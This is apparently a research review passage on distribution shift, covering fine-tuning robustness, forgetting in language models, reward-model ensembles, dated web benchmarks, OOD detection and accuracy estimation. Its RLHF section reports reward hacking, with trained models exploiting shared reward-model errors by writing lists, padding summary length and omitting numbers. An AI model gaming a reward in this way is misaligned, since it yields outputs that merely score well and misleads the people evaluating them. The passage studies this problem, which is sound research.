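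AutoFT relies on the assumption that settings that work under one shift will work under others. There was some reason to expect this, because accuracy under natural shifts is often predictable. Agreement-on-the-line, for example, estimates it from how often models agree with each other. Choi and colleagues tested the assumption in several ways, with mixed results.

On iWildCam, repeating the search with in-distribution validation data gave an OOD score of 35.8, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. With shifted validation images the score was 38.3, so most of the gain came from the shifted data. 200 validation examples were enough for a score of 37.2.

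On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, shifted validation data made less difference. The test images came from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later reproductions of the dataset. Accuracy was 95.1% with in-distribution validation data and between 94.5% and 95.5% with four shifted validation sets. Two of the four did worse than the in-distribution set, including CIFAR-10.1, even though one of the two test sets came from the same distribution. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that every shifted validation set helps.

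AutoFT's settings also did not carry over between tasks. Fine-tuning on iWildCam with an objective chosen for FMoW scored 35.5, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for AutoFT is strongest when the validation shift is of the same kind as the expected shift, such as a new set of camera locations.

*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2023) relies on the developer's knowledge of the shift. It fine-tunes the pretrained model with targeted augmentations, which alter training examples to imitate the expected shift. Qu and Xie reported that this improved OOD performance by 12% on classifying astronomical time series, but by only 0.9% on iWildCam.

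### Forgetting in language models

Language models can also lose abilities when developers fine-tune them. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that much of this loss occurs because fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. On this account, the model largely keeps its old ability but tends to perform the new task on prompts that call for the old one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit the three with showing that a different prompt can bring the old ability back, as this account would suggest.

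Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the cause of forgetting inside the models. They fine-tuned four language models on sequences of tasks and tracked a "function vector" for each task, a list of numbers that represents what the model does with an input. To find it, they gave the model a prompt with wrongly labelled examples, which usually leads to a wrong answer. They then replaced the output of one attention head (a component that passes information between positions in a text) at a time with its average output on correct examples. They identified the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer as the most important for the task, and added up those heads' average outputs to get the function vector.

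They concluded that forgetting came mainly from the model activating the wrong function, and that the old functions were still there. Some scores recovered during later training, which would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the abilities. In one sequence of tasks, Llama 2 7B's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. Penalizing changes to the function vectors during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting.

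The damage was sometimes much greater for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. After Llama 2 7B was trained on a sequence of classification tasks, its average score on four general tests fell by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 points with five examples. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studied this loss mathematically in a simplified model with linear attention. Updating all the attention weights could harm in-context learning, while updating only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, preserved it and improved performance without examples. Also training on prompts with examples mainly helped the target task and made in-context learning worse on other tasks.

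*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) drew a similar distinction between a model's knowledge and its ability to apply that knowledge to a task. It also tested a simple remedy, keeping the bottom layers fixed. Accuracy after a series of fine-tuning stages rose from 11% to 44%, while no other technique exceeded 22%.

Palit and colleagues found that some knowledge does disappear. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose biographies overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model never saw A again, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

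A simple memory model reproduced all three phases. It stores each fact i under a key

kᵢ = √c · μ + √(1 − c) · eᵢ

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one, and c determines how much the keys share. Because of the shared part, training on new facts moves the internal representation h of every old fact in nearly the same way:

change in h ≈ −c · (average error gradient of the new facts)

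If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this common shift pushes every prediction towards that part. The facts in A become inaccessible, but their positions relative to one another hardly change. Later the shift also starts to interfere with the new facts, because normalisation fixes the overall size of each representation, so a large shared component leaves little room for what is specific to each fact. Training then reverses the shift, and A becomes accessible again. Meanwhile, small changes to the representations of individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

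Removing the common shift prevented the collapse in the small language model. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. When the new biographies overlapped with both A and B, however, there was only the slow decline and no collapse. The task-inference account therefore fits sudden losses best. A single accuracy score can't show whether forgetting was sudden or slow.

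### Reward models under optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training the language model causes a distribution shift for the reward model. As the language model learns to score higher, its answers move away from those that people compared to train the reward model, and some may score well only because of the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues presented the problem in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* at the workshop, which Eisenstein helped organise. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is the longer version. The group pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, each with a different random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again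 with different seeds, to produce 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The 25 reward models performed almost identically in-distribution. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models chose the summary people preferred in 71.4% of cases, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

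Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. It trains the language model π to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training and the KL term measures how far π has moved from it. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the answers, especially when λ was small and the language model could move further. Reward models with different pretraining seeds also agreed less than those that shared one.

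An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores, including the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. If four models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −4, the mean is 0 and the minimum is −4, so with the minimum a single low score determines the result. The differences were small in practice, but the mean was usually among the best and the minimum was generally worse.

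These rules require scores on a common scale, which ordinary reward training does not guarantee. It models the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to y₁ as

P(y₂ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where σ converts any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so a reward model could add 100 to every score for a given prompt x without changing its predictions. The group therefore added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

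The choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of rule. The group compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They used best-of-n selection on the Reddit summaries and counted how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences, so it might share some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles also beat single models when a separate language model was the judge, but that judge detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

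Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking when every member made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chatbot's answers were in list form, compared with roughly 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

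These errors probably have more than one source. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so the reward models had learned a real tendency, which optimisation then greatly exaggerated. More varied pretraining is unlikely to correct this, because it does not remove a bias in the fine-tuning data. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there the reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, so agreement among their members is weak evidence that an unusual answer is good.

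Recent work has looked for ways to get the benefits of an ensemble with less computation. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts", trained the result as a reward model on human preferences, and then averaged the experts' weights into a single model of ordinary size. In tests on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, an ordinary reward model's scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, while a larger judge model's scores rose early and then collapsed. The merged model was less prone to this problem, and when four or six of its experts were active for each word in training, it generally outperformed ensembles of four reward models.

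Those four differed only in their random seeds and started from the same fine-tuned model, so the comparison didn't include the more varied pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. The reward models were also weak. On one set of preferences about helpfulness, the best merged model chose the preferred answer 57.6% of the time and the averaged ensemble 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The judge's scores for the merged model declined after their peak, so some reward hacking remained.

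## Measuring how models perform on unfamiliar data

ImageNet-Sketch and the other ImageNet shift test sets are fixed, so they can't measure how a model handles images that appeared on the web after its training ended. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), presented in one of the workshop's spotlight talks, introduced a test that does.

### A test for every year

The group started with 12.7 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an archive that saves copies of web pages about once a month. They dated each pair by the first copy that contained it, which gave dates from 2014 to 2022. For each year, they set aside some pairs for a retrieval task, in which a model must match images with their captions.

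They then trained a series of CLIP models, each on the data up to a certain year, and tested every model on every year. The results form a matrix, where E(i, j) is the score that the model trained on data up to year i gets on data from year j. The diagonal shows how well each model does on the latest year in its training data. Low scores on earlier years mean a model has forgotten something, and low scores on later years are a sign of distribution shift.

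Garg and colleagues also found that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, scored about 8% lower on retrieval with data from 2021–2022 than open models trained on more recent data. OpenAI's models had looked slightly more robust than the open ones on the ImageNet shift test sets.

The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19 and absent on images from Flickr. When the group collected dated web images of ImageNet's classes, OpenAI's models were about 1% behind on average but about 4% behind on motor vehicles. Most of ImageNet's classes change slowly, which helps explain why tests built on them did not reveal the problem.

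Fixed tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong training data. In the largest experiments, filtering the data with an existing CLIP model raised scores on standard tests by 6% but lowered them on the dated retrieval task by more than 5%. The group had preliminary evidence that this filter favours older data.

The obvious remedy is to retrain from scratch every year on all the data so far, but this takes more compute each year. If the first year takes C, the second takes 2C and so on, for a total of T(T + 1)/2 · C over T years. Garg and colleagues instead continued from the last saved model and mixed all the old data with the new, using C each year. This reduces total compute by a factor of (T + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for the four yearly steps of their Flickr and Reddit datasets and 4 for the seven steps of the web data. Retrieval scores stayed close to those from full retraining. Standard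 test scores fell further behind in the larger experiments, and closing most of that gap lowered the reduction in compute to a factor of about 2.7.

Replaying old data mainly improved performance on earlier years. In one set of experiments on the web data, models that continued training on new data alone averaged 52.6 on those years, while models that also replayed old data averaged 62.1. Averaging the weights of old and new models, much as WiSE-FT does, scored 55.2. On later years, all these methods scored about 41, and full retraining scored only 41.8.

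### Recognising an unfamiliar input

An ImageNet classifier can only choose among 1,000 classes, so any class it picks for an object outside them is wrong. The best it can do is flag the image as unfamiliar, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. This is a different task from classifying a familiar object correctly under a shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Han and colleagues, still treats the two as separate problems.

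*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), another spotlight paper, compared methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A detector gives each image x a score S(x) and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold λ. In this field, "OOD" usually refers to a new class of object, so a drawing of a lemon counts as in-distribution for an ImageNet classifier, which already has a lemon class.

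The first version of OpenOOD relied mostly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Version 1.5 added results for nearly 40 methods on the full ImageNet, a test on 200 ImageNet classes that needs less computing, and initial results for two foundation models. It also supplied separate images for tuning the detectors, because some earlier researchers had tuned theirs on the test images.

The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar classes, and "far" sets, which are easier. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, which would be 50% if the detector were guessing.

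| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

MSP, the simplest method, flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images, and ASH removes part of the network's internal activity before computing a score. No method was best everywhere. ASH had the best near score on ImageNet among methods applied to an ordinary classifier, but it beat MSP by only about 2 points and did much worse on CIFAR-10. Combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered images, gave the highest near score on ImageNet, 82.16%.

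Some methods train on examples of unfamiliar images. This helped mainly when the test images resembled those examples.

Zhang and colleagues then made the test more realistic by adding familiar objects under covariate shift, including blurred photographs and the renditions in ImageNet-R, which a good detector should accept. Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near sets, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The best combination reached only 69.7%. Developers who add such a detector to a robust classifier may therefore lose some of that robustness, because the detector will reject images that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

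The two foundation models were CLIP, used zero-shot, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. The group compared them with a network of the same type trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was much better on the far sets, but the results on the near sets were inconclusive. DINOv2, with a final layer trained on ImageNet, was better in every comparison. Few existing detectors work with zero-shot CLIP, so the group considered it too early to judge. "Unfamiliar" also means less here, because either foundation model may have seen the supposedly new objects during pretraining.

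### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that adopts a model may have many records from its own patients before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and Kolter introduced agreement-on-the-line in 2022 as a way to estimate a model's accuracy in such situations.

It starts from the pattern behind effective robustness: under many shifts, models' accuracies in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution lie close to a straight line,

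Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which has much the same purpose here as the logit. Finding a and b this way requires OOD labels. The 2022 study found that agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, often follows a line with the same a and b. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the method has four steps.

1. Train at least three models for the task.
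2. Measure how often each pair agrees, both on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Fit a line to these results to find a and b.
4. Measure each model's ID accuracy, using labels, and convert it into an OOD estimate with a and b.

For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in-distribution should have about 78% out-of-distribution.

The method needs models that make different mistakes. Networks trained from scratch usually do, but copies of one foundation model stay similar after light fine-tuning, so they agree too often on OOD data and the estimates are too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024), the longer version of a workshop poster, tests three ways to make the copies differ: starting each with a different random head, changing the order of the training data, and training each on a different random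 subset.

Only the random heads worked reliably. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with subsets. For small language models answering questions about Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, respectively. Random heads may have a drawback when developers fine-tune the whole network, because Kumar and colleagues had found that starting from an untrained head can distort the pretrained features.

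Language models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also followed a common line after fine-tuning, so a developer could combine existing models. On most of the shifts in the main comparison, the method was more accurate than estimates based on a model's confidence. On ImageNetV2, however, its error was 8.4%, compared with 3.0% for the best confidence-based method.

That comparison left out shifts on which agreement did not closely follow a line, including those in iWildCam and in Camelyon17, which contains medical images from different laboratories. Users can check the fit without labels, so a poor fit at least serves as a warning. The method also failed for models used zero-shot, and Saxena and colleagues advised against relying on it alone.

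Concept shift is a more basic problem. Suppose the second hospital has the same mix of patients, but the same symptoms carry a different risk there. The inputs have not changed, so the models would agree as often as before. The method would predict no loss of accuracy, even if the models had become much less accurate.

### When in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide

How much this matters depends on how common concept shift is. Peng Cui, the workshop's first speaker, co-wrote a study of this question, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper, an earlier version of the tabular study discussed in connection with concept shift, covers 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of them according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to its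 results.

To separate the causes, the researchers used a method that Namkoong, in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, explains in detail. Let P be the training distribution, Q the target distribution and L the model's error. The method constructs a third distribution, S, of inputs that are reasonably common in both P and Q. It then splits the change in average error into three parts:

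- from P to S, with the training data's relationship between inputs and labels
- from that relationship to the target's, with the inputs still drawn from S
- from S to Q, with the target's relationship

The middle part measures concept shift, because only the relationship between inputs and labels changes. The other two measure covariate shift.

For seven of the shifts, Liu and colleagues trained models with 22 algorithms, using 200 settings for each, and checked how closely accuracy on the target followed accuracy on the training distribution. An R² of 1 would mean that the two accuracies, plotted against each other for every model, fell exactly on a straight line.

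| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
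| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The fit was best for the two shifts in the last rows, where covariate shift dominated. Among the other five, it was weaker and did not closely follow the share of concept shift. The group created the last shift artificially by changing the proportion of younger and older Californians, because they found so few natural examples dominated by covariate shift.

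Cui and the other three therefore think a robustness result means little unless researchers say which kind of shift they tested. Ranking models on a collection of shifts makes sense under covariate shift, where one model can be best everywhere, but under concept shift a model may have to get worse in one place to get better in another. This is consistent with the results for images and text. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph usually contains the information they need, whereas a row of census data often leaves out something important.

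The income example shows how finding the cause can help. The largest differences between California and Puerto Rico were among college-educated people in occupations such as management and education. Namkoong points out in the slides that many of these jobs depend on language, that the two places have different official languages, and that the model had no information about language. Adding this information improved the California model's performance in Puerto Rico.

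### When only some outcomes are known

Sometimes the missing information is the label. Doctors order tests for patients they consider at risk, so hospital records show who had a disease only among those tested. A model trained on these records may be wrong about everyone else. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023), a spotlight paper, addresses this problem using health data from UK Biobank. A domain constraint is outside knowledge that limits the possible answers, such as how common the disease is in the whole population. Suppose doctors test 100 of 1,000 people and find 20 cases, and other research puts the disease's prevalence at 3%. That implies about 30 cases in total, so about 10 of the 900 untested people have the disease.

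### Choosing a language model for a new task

A related problem is choosing a language model for a new task when there are no correct answers to test the candidates against. In *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023) made this choice using existing benchmark results. For each of 18 models, they trained a simple predictor of whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on its results on similar questions. The new task is out-of-distribution for these predictors, so the method also estimates how reliable they are and uses the best all-round model when they seem unreliable. Across 29 datasets, the method averaged 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for always using the best all-round model and 77.3% for a perfect choice on each dataset. It would have reached 73.5% with exact knowledge of each predictor's reliability, so much of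 the shortfall came from errors in the reliability estimates.

Later routing benchmarks also include cost. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) describes RouterBench as containing 405,467 answers from 11 models, each with a quality score and a price.

### Testing large models on unfamiliar tasks in 2025 and 2026

Data that is clearly unfamiliar to a large model has become harder to find, because web-scale training data may already include the test or something close to it. One response, used in the ARC-AGI tests, is to write new tasks that people can solve without special knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. Later models scored far higher.

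The third version places a system in small, game-like environments without explaining the rules, so the system has to work out what to do by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Scores have risen sharply since then, but the March results remain the clearest measure of performance on an unfamiliar kind of task, because developers could prepare for the test once it was public.
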